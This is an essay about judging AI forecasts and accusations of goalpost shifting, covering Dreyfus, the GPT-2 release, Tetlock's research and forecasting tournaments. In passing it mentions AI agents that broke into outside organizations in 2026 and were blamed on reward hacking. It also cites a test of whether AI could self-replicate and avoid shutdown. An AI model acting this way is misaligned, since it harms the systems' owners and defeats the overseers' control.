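In April and May 2023, after a larger forecasting tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptical of the danger. The skeptics, nine of whom had strong records as general forecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project. The worried group, all specialists, spent a median of 31 hours.

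At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.1%. After eight weeks the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The arguments may have caused only part of this small change. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4.

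The participants then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates. For each question, they estimated the chance of a yes and the chance of catastrophe given each answer. To show how informative the better questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some event at 20%. If the event happens, the person's estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is 25, as the rule about expected posteriors requires. Someone who has written down these numbers can't later call the event irrelevant without contradicting them.

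One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A yes would worry the skeptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said demonstrations would change their minds. The worried group would be reassured by a no, because years of progress would have passed without those abilities appearing. Among the other leading questions, the worried group cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability mattered little to either group, though they take up much of the public argument.

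The researchers expect even the answer to the METR question to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Both groups also put great weight on whether their own peers would change their minds. If everyone is waiting for their peers to move first, a clear result might have less effect than we would expect from each person's numbers.

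Most of the questions resolve in 2030, and nobody appears to have declared the METR question settled early. The 2026 break-ins don't settle it by themselves, since an agent can break into another organization's computers without being able to survive there on its own.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had similar results. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. They found that participants rarely abandoned their original theories and that the projects seldom produced a clear winner, though most led to a better understanding of the problem. One participant said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the sample leaves out pairs who gave up.

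The participants in the AI project disagreed mainly about things that no question resolving by 2030 could settle, such as whether a more intelligent species tends to wipe out a less intelligent one. The worried and skeptical groups both thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The researchers also left open how much a group that turns out to be right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100. The participants could still agree on that before the 2030 questions resolve.

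## Whether outsiders can spot a revision

Most people who make predictions about AI never agree on terms with an opponent. An outsider who suspects that one of them has changed a standard has to work out the terms from what the person published. Much of that work requires no knowledge of machine learning:

1. Find the original wording and its date. This takes only reading, though it can take a lot of searching, and a critic's paraphrase won't do.
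2. Check whether the person had cited failures on the test as evidence for their view. This also takes only reading. If they had, the symmetry test applies to them.
3. Check whether they had published the new interpretation before the result. The dates usually settle this, but it can take an expert to tell whether an old technical passage makes the same point as the new one.
4. Look for an admission. Anyone can see whether the person has admitted a mistake, but it may take an expert to judge whether they admitted enough.
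5. Look for a new test that could go against them. Anyone can see whether they have named one, but an expert may have to say whether they run any real risk of failing it.

These steps don't show whether the new standard is better than the old one, which is the kind of question Goldman's novice can't answer. They work best against people who change a standard quietly, and much less well against people who openly adopt a bad one for reasons that sound good.

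### Dreyfus and the chess program

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in a paper for the RAND Corporation. Two years later he lost a game of chess to MacHack, a program Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT. People often tell this as the story of a skeptic who said computers would never play decent chess. Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack* quotes Greenblatt recalling that Dreyfus had made statements "of the form" that computers would never be any good at chess.

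In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He added, mocking Herbert Simon's ten-year prediction, that the world championship was only two years away. The word "still" shows that he was describing the programs of 1965, not making a forecast.

After the match, a newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game with a phrase from Dreyfus's paper as its only comment. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) reproduces the phrase with an ellipsis in place of "still". Dreyfus complained that he had been misquoted. Seymour Papert, the MIT researcher who had arranged the match, asked whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

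Papert's question was fair, because Dreyfus had made stronger claims elsewhere in the paper. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas. He thought digital computers could handle two of them, simple association and simple formal problems such as checkers, but not a third, everyday activities such as using language. He put chess and go in the fourth, which he called "amenable to only a small extent". In his summary he wrote more bluntly that significant progress there would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer.

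Dreyfus argued that a chess program can't examine every line of play, so it needs rules of thumb to decide which moves to ignore. Those rules rely on ideas such as danger. But whether one piece is in danger depends on the whole position, including whether other pieces are in danger, so an exact definition of danger is circular. People avoid this problem because they can leave the idea as vague as the situation allows. He accepted that a machine could calculate every possible game in principle, but not in practice.

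An outsider can do most of the check in this case. The newsletter misquoted him, and the original wording already supported his reading of the sentence. The paper also didn't rule out a weak program, and MacHack was weak. According to *MacHack Attack*, the program drew one game and lost four in its first tournament, which gave it a provisional rating of 1239, the level of a weak club player.

But Dreyfus had also treated the programs' poor play as evidence that AI was close to its limits, so by the symmetry test he owed a small concession when a program improved. In 1972 he granted that MacHack was reasonably competent and had beaten him, though he credited his own criticism with embarrassing researchers into writing it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought he had admitted the defeat "a trifle gracelessly". Dreyfus then said that MacHack had stopped improving, as one would expect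 given the limitations of digital computers. He therefore counted the program's later defeats for his theory without counting its progress against it. His claim about digital computers was still open to refutation, and Deep Blue's success in 1997 refuted it for chess.

Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus had never said how well a program must play to count as significant progress. If MacHack's play wasn't significant, the limit Dreyfus described might lie beyond what most people can do, and he had no grounds for calling researchers deluded. If it was significant, his method had wrongly placed chess beyond the limit. A reader who knows nothing about chess can follow this argument.

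It is harder to judge whether chess differs in kind from checkers, as Dreyfus claimed. Papert suggested that a position has an average of about 30 legal moves in chess and 7 in checkers, and called this a difference of degree. An outsider would have to rely on someone else's judgment of whether he was right.

The popular story is therefore roughly right about the paper but wrong about the famous sentence. It also leaves out Simon, whose ten-year deadline for a computer to become world chess champion passed in 1967, when MacHack was nowhere near that level. Because Simon had given a date, his prediction failed much more clearly than Dreyfus's.

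### OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss the policy again in six months. In May it added a dated update to the same page, announcing a larger version and a policy of gradual release. OpenAI released the full model before the end of the year.

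The words "too dangerous" don't appear in the post. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an open letter asking the company to release the model, already attributed "too dangerous to release" to media coverage. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time. Many reports then appeared on the same day about an AI so dangerous that OpenAI couldn't release it, although OpenAI had given the milder reason in its email.

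"Too dangerous to release" is a reasonable paraphrase of a decision to withhold a model for fear of misuse, but it leaves out OpenAI's doubts. OpenAI's staff may also have used stronger words in interviews than in the 2019 post. Later versions of the story go much further. The blog post *AI Is Too Dangerous So They Hid It?* (2026) says OpenAI declared that it would never release the finished model. Anyone who opens the 2019 post can see that this is wrong.

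OpenAI also probably didn't make a prediction that failed. The staff described what people could do with such models and gave no probability or date. Two critics at the time had better objections, which don't depend on OpenAI having called the model too dangerous. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release wasn't particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but questioned the fanfare.

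Willison noted that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20. Nobody could do that in 2019, when OpenAI held GPT-2 back, even if its caution looks quaint now. Some defenders reply that the machine-written posts now all over social media prove OpenAI right. Most of those posts presumably come from later and stronger models, so they support the worry about language models in general much more than the decision to hold back GPT-2.

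In March 2025, OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety that attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an older view of AGI as a single sudden leap. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 post, denied that this view had played any part. He thought the new account set a burden of proof under which safety concerns count as alarmist unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He conceded that releasing the model immediately would probably have been fine, but argued that this didn't make it responsible given what people knew then.

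The 2019 documents support Brundage. The original post is about spam and fake news and doesn't mention AGI. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., August 2019) explains that staged release left time between versions to analyze risks and benefits. OpenAI may have had reasons it didn't publish, and Brundage was defending a decision he had helped make. But an outsider can see, without knowing how language models work, that OpenAI's 2025 explanation is missing from what it published at the time.

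### The composite critic

Comparing one person's dated statements also keeps an outsider from mistaking several people's views for one person's shifting position. Hofstadter, Bender and Koller, and Marcus didn't retreat from one claim to the next, though their claims about chess, meaning and world models can look like one skeptic's retreat when read in date order. Hofstadter gave up his claim in public, Bender and Koller's argument was never about chess, and Marcus had been asking for world models since before GPT-3 existed.

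When some skeptics admit they were wrong, the group can look even more as if it has shifted the goalposts. Suppose that, of 100 skeptics, 40 say only a thinking machine could become chess champion and 60 say only a thinking machine could hold a conversation. A machine wins the championship, and the 40 admit they were wrong and stop calling themselves skeptics. A journalist who interviews skeptics before and after the match finds that the share naming chess has fallen from 40% to zero, and that all of them now name conversation. The group appears to have dropped chess as soon as a machine mastered it, although nobody changed their standard. If the 40 had kept insisting on chess, the group would have looked more consistent.

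To show that a camp has changed its position, a critic needs statements from the same named people before and after the result, or a survey that asks the same people the same question both times.

Dreyfus made this mistake about enthusiasts. To show that AI researchers exaggerated, he quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the cybernetician Ross Ashby alongside Simon, and Papert objected that neither Wiener nor Ashby had led work on AI programs. Wiener had said that chess machines could match the textbook moves into the middle game, but Dreyfus left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when the machines went wrong they would "commit absurdities". Ashby had praised a computer's proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal because it was so simple that it took about three lines. Dreyfus left out that reason and mocked him for getting excited about a trivial theorem.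 Dreyfus still had a point about Ashby, who thought the proof settled for good that machines can produce something new, although a version of it dated from around 300 AD.

Simon did make the prediction about chess, so Dreyfus didn't need a composite to criticize him. But Dreyfus also accused Simon and his co-authors of keeping silent about their chess program's failures. Papert noticed that, four pages later, Dreyfus quotes the same men calling the chess programs mediocre. An outsider could have caught the contradiction by reading to the end of the chapter on games.

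Critics of the pessimists also merge different people's views into one. The staff who held back GPT-2 feared spam and fake news, Yudkowsky's main argument is about extinction and has no date, and Kokotajlo published dates. Combining them produces a "doomer" who predicted that GPT-2 would end the world and has kept moving the date since, a view none of them held. As with the chess skeptics, the people who drop out also distort the picture. People who stop worrying after their date passes no longer give warnings, so those who still give warnings with dates all name a future year. The group will seem to keep postponing its predictions even if no member has ever moved a date. Some members have moved theirs, and Kokotajlo did so openly.

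Outsiders can make the opposite mistake with organizations and overlook a real revision. Several people who signed the GPT-2 post, including Amodei, Clark and Brundage, have since left OpenAI. When the company gave a new explanation of its decision in 2025, possibly no individual had changed their mind. The company's account still changed, and it is fair to hold a company to what it has published.

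### How well people notice a changed standard

Hindsight bias makes the outsider's task harder. Students in Fischhoff and Beyth's 1975 study misremembered their own forecasts, but people also misjudge what others could have foreseen. In another experiment published that year, Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings. They tended to rate the ending they had heard as more likely than did people who had heard none, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know it.

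An outsider who knows the result can therefore go wrong in two ways. Knowing that GPT-2 did little harm, he may think the caution of 2019 was obviously silly and be too quick to accuse those who urged it. Or, knowing that Deep Blue won by calculation, he may feel that chess was never much of a test of thought, and overlook a skeptic who quietly dropped chess because the new standard seems like what sensible people always believed. Reading the original text helps with both errors, though the reader still knows the result.

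People also seem to notice inconsistency more in opponents than in allies. During the 2004 US presidential campaign, the psychologist Drew Westen and his colleagues showed 15 committed Democrats and 15 committed Republicans statements in which George W. Bush and John Kerry appeared to contradict themselves. Each group saw more contradiction in the other party's candidate. The study was small and included only men with strong party loyalties, and a contradiction isn't the same as a changed standard, but readers who have already taken a side in the argument over AI are in a similar position.

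Other research suggests that people can change a standard without realizing it. In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which people assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief, and the candidate had either formal education or experience on the street. Participants tended to rate education as more important when the man had it than when the woman did. The bias disappeared when they had to commit to criteria before learning the candidate's sex. If people don't notice that they are changing a standard, an outsider shouldn't expect them to announce it and can't infer dishonesty from their silence.

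Language models could do much of the searching, since they can read everything a person has published. In a 2023 test on documents with planted contradictions, GPT-4 did best of several models and sometimes outperformed people, but it was unreliable on contradictions that depended on context. Models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence of what they can do now. Finding a contradiction also doesn't prove that someone shifted the goalposts, because a fair correction contradicts the earlier statement too. Cotra's trouble with her AI scorers is a reason to check any quotation or verdict a model supplies against the original.

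None of these studies shows how well people or models detect moved goalposts, and no well-known experiment seems to test this directly. Such an experiment would need pairs of dated statements, some with an unacknowledged change of standard, some with a fair correction and some with no change. Readers would classify each pair, with the speaker's camp swapped for half the readers. The researchers would need to count false accusations as well as missed shifts, since a reader who accuses everyone would miss no shifts. One person can use part of this design by hiding the speaker's name, or by asking a model to judge the same pair twice with the speaker's side reversed.

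### Gaps in the record

Every step of the check depends on finding what people published, and some of it is gone. People delete social media posts, and web archives don't save everything. Authors also revise pages without marking the change. OpenAI avoided this in 2019 by adding a dated update below its original text. A printed work may also exist in several versions. Papert mentions that Dreyfus's paper circulated in typescript in December 1965 and appeared in print in 1967 with major changes. Papert's own memo was a draft marked "not for distribution", and its appendix on chess was still "to come".

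A critic can quote one sentence from a paid newsletter to readers who can't see the paragraph around it. Podcasts are hard to search and easy to misquote, and they are the source of both Hofstadter's change of mind about AI and Chollet's "dead end" remark. People who mostly talk leave fewer precise statements to check than people who mostly write, so they may look more consistent than they are. Failing to find an admission is therefore weak evidence that the person never made one, especially if they give a lot of interviews.

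Critics also choose which parts of a record to repeat. *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)* (surprisetalk, 2026) is a post on the forum Hacker News that links to an old article, and a commenter there called for a compilation of such "classic OpenAI moments". Such a list would leave out everything OpenAI got right, and at least one entry would be a claim that does not appear in OpenAI's own announcement. Dreyfus was also selective, repeatedly telling the story of a chess program that lost to a ten-year-old in 1960. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books found this less interesting than Dreyfus's own loss to a later program.

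As with Marcus's lists of model errors, a count of someone's misses means little without the total number of predictions. A forecaster who got 180 of 200 predictions right made 20 mistakes, while one who got five of ten right made only five and will look better in a list of mistakes despite being wrong five times as often. An outsider needs the whole list of predictions to see the difference. Brooks and Cotra published theirs before the results came in, but for most people who argue about AI, someone would have to compile the list first.

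## Whether goalpost shifting is a sign of unreliable reasoning

An outsider who has the whole list of someone's predictions and finds a shift in it still has to decide what the shift means. Anyone who shifts the goalposts keeps more confidence in a claim than the result allows, so they have reasoned badly about that claim. But people who make the accusation usually want their audience to go further and trust the person less on other questions, including questions that nobody can settle yet. That only follows if four things are true:

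1. Outsiders can recognize a shift when they see one.
2. Unreliable reasoners shift the goalposts more often than reliable ones.
3. People who are unreliable on questions that have resolved are also unreliable on questions that haven't.
4. The shifts that outsiders see are a fair sample of the shifts that people make.

Outsiders can recognize some shifts by comparing dated texts, but they will miss others and see a few that did not happen. The other three claims depend on how people reason and on which people the critics choose to examine.

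### Do unreliable reasoners shift more often?

Tetlock came close to testing this in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). He asked experts on world politics to forecast events in the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada, and went back to them once he knew what had happened. An expert who had expected Soviet communism to survive could say, for example, that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. The table gives the experts' average ratings for the Soviet case on a nine-point scale.

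| | Experts who were wrong | Experts who were right |
|---|---|---|
| "It almost happened" | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Background conditions changed | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| Only the timing was off | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Forecasting proves little | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Confidence afterwards | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The experts who were wrong agreed much more strongly with all four defences, and they stayed almost as confident as the experts who were right.

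Canada was the exception to this pattern, perhaps partly because the 1995 referendum on Quebec's independence failed by about one percentage point. After a vote that close, even an expert with nothing to defend could think that Canada had almost broken up.

Experts who scored high on a measure of preference for firm answers and simple explanations were especially likely to say that their failed forecasts had almost come true. In another part of the research, the same kind of expert was especially likely to reject claims that history had nearly gone differently when those claims would have undermined their favorite account of the past. So they accepted or rejected the idea that events could easily have gone another way depending on which answer protected their view.

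Tetlock warned that the defences may be justified. The Soviet coup might have come close to succeeding, and if it did, an expert who says so is describing history accurately. Tetlock thought one reader could see a willingness to consider near misses as open-mindedness, while another could see it as an excuse.

The bigger difficulty is that only people who were wrong need a defence. If every expert, careful or careless, said "it almost happened" after each failure and never after a success, the study would have found the same difference between experts who were wrong and experts who were right. The defence would then show only that the expert had been wrong this time, which the outsider already knew from the outcome. Even a careful forecaster will be wrong on about one in five of their 80% predictions, and will sometimes have a good reason to blame bad luck.

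A better test would look only at people whose forecasts had failed and compare how well those who conceded and those who made excuses did on other questions. Tetlock's 2005 book comes closer because it follows experts across many forecasts over almost 20 years. He divided them into "foxes", who know many small things and distrust grand ideas, and "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere. According to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment* this was the one trait that separated the more accurate experts from the less accurate ones. Years of experience and forecasting within one's own specialty did not.

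Tetlock also compared how far the experts changed their minds after a surprise with how far they should have, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved the wrong way.

The invented skeptic believed with probability 0.80 that AI systems couldn't reason generally and, by their own estimates, should have dropped to 0.47 after a machine passed the test. A skeptic who moved as far as the foxes did would stop at about 0.61, and one who moved as far as the hedgehogs did would stop at about 0.74. Both would still be too confident by their own estimates. If neither publishes a probability, an outsider will only hear that both remain skeptical.

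This is the best evidence that poor updating and poor forecasting go together, since the hedgehogs did worse on both, but it only concerns group averages. The experts as a whole barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance, so the foxes were reliable only compared with the hedgehogs.

### What accurate forecasters do when they change their minds

In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied a much larger set of forecasts, from a US government tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The 515 forecasters could revise their probabilities on 481 questions about world politics as often as they liked. The researchers measured how often each person revised a forecast, how large the revisions were, and how often the person deliberately entered the same number again.

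To avoid the problem in Tetlock's study, they randomly split each person's questions into two halves, then measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other. A habit could therefore predict accuracy only if it reflected something about the person, not just one lucky or unlucky question.

Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions were the most accurate. Their Brier scores, which run from 0 to 1 with lower being better, averaged about 0.15, compared with about 0.22 for those who made large, infrequent revisions. The typical forecaster made about two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at a time, while the "superforecasters", the top 2% each season, made about five and moved by 11 points.

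Smaller concessions are not necessarily better. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's scores with each revision shrunk by 30%, accuracy got worse, and most people would have done slightly better if they had moved further. People who made small revisions were more accurate mainly because they had started closer to the truth and had less to correct. That explanation doesn't apply to a skeptic who makes a small concession after a large error.

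The study's closest measure of refusing to change one's mind was how often people re-entered the same forecast, and it was a poor indicator of accuracy. By itself, it had almost no correlation with accuracy on the other questions (0.04). When the researchers controlled for people's other habits, those who often repeated a forecast were slightly less accurate. When they also controlled for intelligence and other test scores, that association was too small to distinguish from zero.

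The tournament's organizers wrote the questions and decided how they resolved, so forecasters couldn't change what counted as being right. The study therefore doesn't test whether people who replace one standard with another are worse forecasters, though it does support the idea that people who adjust readily to news are better ones.

Atanasov and colleagues also studied questions that were open for a median of 81 days, during which news usually came in small pieces. They warn that their results may not hold where a few large surprises matter most, as in clinical drug trials. In AI, benchmark scores can rise gradually for months before one new model makes a large jump, as OpenAI's o3 did on ARC-AGI-1. They also suggest that mostly American forecasters may feel less strongly about a change of leader in Zimbabwe than about a question central to US politics. People who argue about AI in public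 usually care a great deal about the answer.

### Does unreliability carry over to open questions?

Accuracy seems to carry over between questions of the same kind. In the tournament, people's accuracy on one half of the questions correlated at 0.75 with their accuracy on the other half, and their revision habits were even more stable. Accounting for past accuracy also made those habits much less informative, reducing the predictive weight of revision size by about three-quarters. Anyone with an adequate record of a person's accuracy therefore gains little from watching how that person changes their mind. The habits are most useful when no such record exists yet, which is the normal situation in arguments about AI.

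The most important questions, such as whether advanced AI will kill everyone, are of a different kind. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to find out whether people who are accurate on short-term questions tend to hold particular views about long-term dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting, with incentives to be accurate and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

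By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
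| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Sarma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023 and found the same error among AI experts and superforecasters. Since nearly all good forecasters made this error, it is at most weak evidence that a skeptic who also made it is a bad forecaster.

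Forecasters, by contrast, expected too much progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Specialists tended to expect faster change than superforecasters on both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant and probably slightly more accurate than that formula, but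 no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with what people thought about long-term risks. The most and least accurate quarters of participants didn't hold systematically different views about the danger from AI or anything else.

Nobody knows yet which of those long-term views are right, so this can't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions. Skilled forecasters may reason better about extinction but have too little evidence to converge on an answer. The participants were also a fairly select group, and a trait that varies little within a group is hard to correlate with anything else. But asking only the most accurate forecasters about the risk from AI would have produced much the same range of answers as asking all the participants.

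Outsiders treat a shift in goalposts as an indirect sign of poor judgment. If direct measurements of accuracy don't show whose view of extinction to believe, an indirect sign is unlikely to show it either.

Other work supports the same conclusion, though more weakly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes in its review of earlier research that skill in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to another. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on computers with subjective experience, found that people who were better at guessing their colleagues' answers held mostly the same views as everyone else. Four of the roughly 50 correlations it tested looked significant, but none survived a correction for running so many tests. However, guessing colleagues' answers is a different skill from answering the questions correctly.

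Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Sarma and colleagues consider extending track records to distant questions an open problem. When more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, researchers will be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different long-term views from less accurate forecasters.

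A forecaster's record should count toward a later claim when the same theory supports both. Goldman's astronomer uses one theory to predict this year's eclipse and the one in 2130, so each success supports the later prediction. Someone who correctly forecast scores on MATH may have a good theory of how language models improve, and deserves attention on next year's benchmarks. But that theory may have no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine would share human values.

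### Whose shifts do outsiders see?

Anyone who looks for goalpost shifts among skeptics and pessimists can find them. Learning whether these people are less reliable than others requires looking just as hard at those who forecast fast progress or safe outcomes.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best documented example. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he listed many predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he graded the 2009 list himself and counted 127 of 147 predictions, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions. They judged slightly less than a third to be plainly true and about a third to be plainly false.

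Kurzweil got part of his higher score by reinterpreting words in his predictions. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, a commenter quotes his explanation that devices were starting to contain "2, 4, 8… computers each", because their chips had several processing cores. Another commenter objected that a multi-core chip is one computer, and was in the 1990s too. Kurzweil changed the standard after the result, which protected his claim from being counted as wrong.

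The rest of the difference has more innocent explanations. Kurzweil's wording was often vague, and people are likely to read their own vague sentences more generously than strangers do. The volunteers may not have known about some recent products. The two sides also counted predictions differently. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional. A grader who counts this as one prediction marks it wrong, while one who counts it as two gives Kurzweil credit for predicting that local roads would not change.

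The predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers rated 12% of them true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide about the rest. Some of Kurzweil's admirers think he is mostly right but about a decade early. He can hardly use that defence himself. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying rates of change because technology businesses so often fail by getting the timing wrong.

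His record also includes successes. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Quoting only his claim about the dozen computers would misrepresent him as much as quoting only a skeptic's worst sentence would misrepresent the skeptic.

Other enthusiasts have adopted loose definitions of general AI, as OpenAI's president and Huang did in 2026. Enthusiasts tend to lower the bar before a machine clears it, whereas skeptics tend to raise it afterward. Raising the bar is easy to notice because it follows a famous success and sounds grudging, but lowering it can pass for an announcement of progress.

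When AI agents broke into outside organizations in 2026, the incidents tested the predictions of people who had expected AI systems to be safe. Barnett and his colleagues could blame reward hacking without shifting the goalposts, because they had listed it as a likely risk beforehand. Someone who had said developers had their agents under control, but now says a badly trained model isn't a fair test of AI safety, is using the defence that the test was never the right one.

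Few studies look at several camps together. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyzes five well-known cases: the researchers who launched the field at Dartmouth College, the skeptics Dreyfus and Searle, the enthusiast Kurzweil, and Omohundro's warning about the drives of AI systems. Five cases chosen because they were famous can't give a rate of goalpost shifting for each camp, but choosing cases from several camps at least avoids assuming that only one side does it.

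Goalpost shifting is easiest to catch in people who keep records. Brooks, a skeptic, made dated predictions and published a first "self appraisal" a year later in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019), so anyone can compare his explanations about driverless cars with his original words. Most commentators, in every camp, have published nothing so easy to check.

### How much one shift should count

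This example uses invented numbers, because no well-known study measures how often reliable and unreliable reasoners shift the goalposts. An outsider thinks a commentator is equally likely to be a reliable or an unreliable reasoner. After a failed prediction, unreliable reasoners shift the goalposts 60% of the time and reliable ones 40% of the time.

Suppose a commentator is 50% likely to be an unreliable reasoner, and that after a failed prediction, unreliable reasoners shift the goalposts 60% of the time and reliable ones 40% of the time. If his prediction fails and he shifts, the probability that he is unreliable rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20), or 60%. If he concedes instead, it falls to 40%. An outsider who initially thought he was only 20% likely to be unreliable would raise that to about 27% after seeing him shift.

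A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is weak evidence. If unreliable reasoners shifted goalposts 80% of the time and reliable ones 20%, seeing a shift would take the outsider from 50% to 80%. Tetlock's comparison of hedgehogs and foxes suggests a real difference, but his figures measure how far people moved their beliefs on average and can't be converted into rates of goalpost shifting.

Mistakes in recognizing a shift weaken the cue further. Suppose the outsider notices 70% of real shifts and wrongly sees one in 20% of the cases without a shift. He will think he sees a shift in 50% of the unreliable reasoner's cases (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) and in 40% of the reliable one's (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2). The ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.25, and his suspicion rises only to about 56%.

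How the example reached the outsider matters even more. Suppose a critic searches ten failed predictions by the same person, on separate subjects, and publishes one shift. With the original rates, the chance of finding at least one shift among ten is more than 99% for both kinds of reasoner, so the example is almost no evidence of which kind the person is, however clear the shift. If the critic reports all ten cases, and the person shifted in six and conceded in four, the ratio is 1.5² = 2.25 and the suspicion rises to 69%.

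A resolved probability forecast can be stronger evidence about someone's reasoning than goalpost shifting. In the persuasion tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. An AI won gold, and that one result favors the experts' view of AI progress by 3.7 to 1, although both groups thought it very unlikely.

### Repeated shifts on one issue

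Shifting the goalposts three times on the same issue looks much worse than doing it once. If the three shifts were independent, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and the outsider's suspicion would rise from 50% to 77%.

But shifts on the same issue are rarely independent. A skeptic committed to the view that language models don't understand anything will probably reject each new test for the same reason as the last. Suppose that after a first shift on some issue, both kinds of reasoner shift again 90% of the time. Each later shift then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the suspicion stays at 60% however many follow. Three shifts on three unrelated issues would be stronger evidence of a habit.

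The tournament's AI questions show the same effect. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each of the four questions and multiplying the results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four results happened mainly because language models improved faster than most people expected, and anyone who had expected that would have done better on every question. The four results together are stronger evidence than one alone, but much weaker than 65 to 1.

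A string of postponed dates can also look like repeated goalpost shifting when the forecaster hasn't changed their view. Suppose a pessimist gives a catastrophe a 20% chance in each year that it hasn't yet happened. The median date is then a little over three years away. It is still that far away after a quiet year, so the date the pessimist publishes moves one year later with each quiet year.

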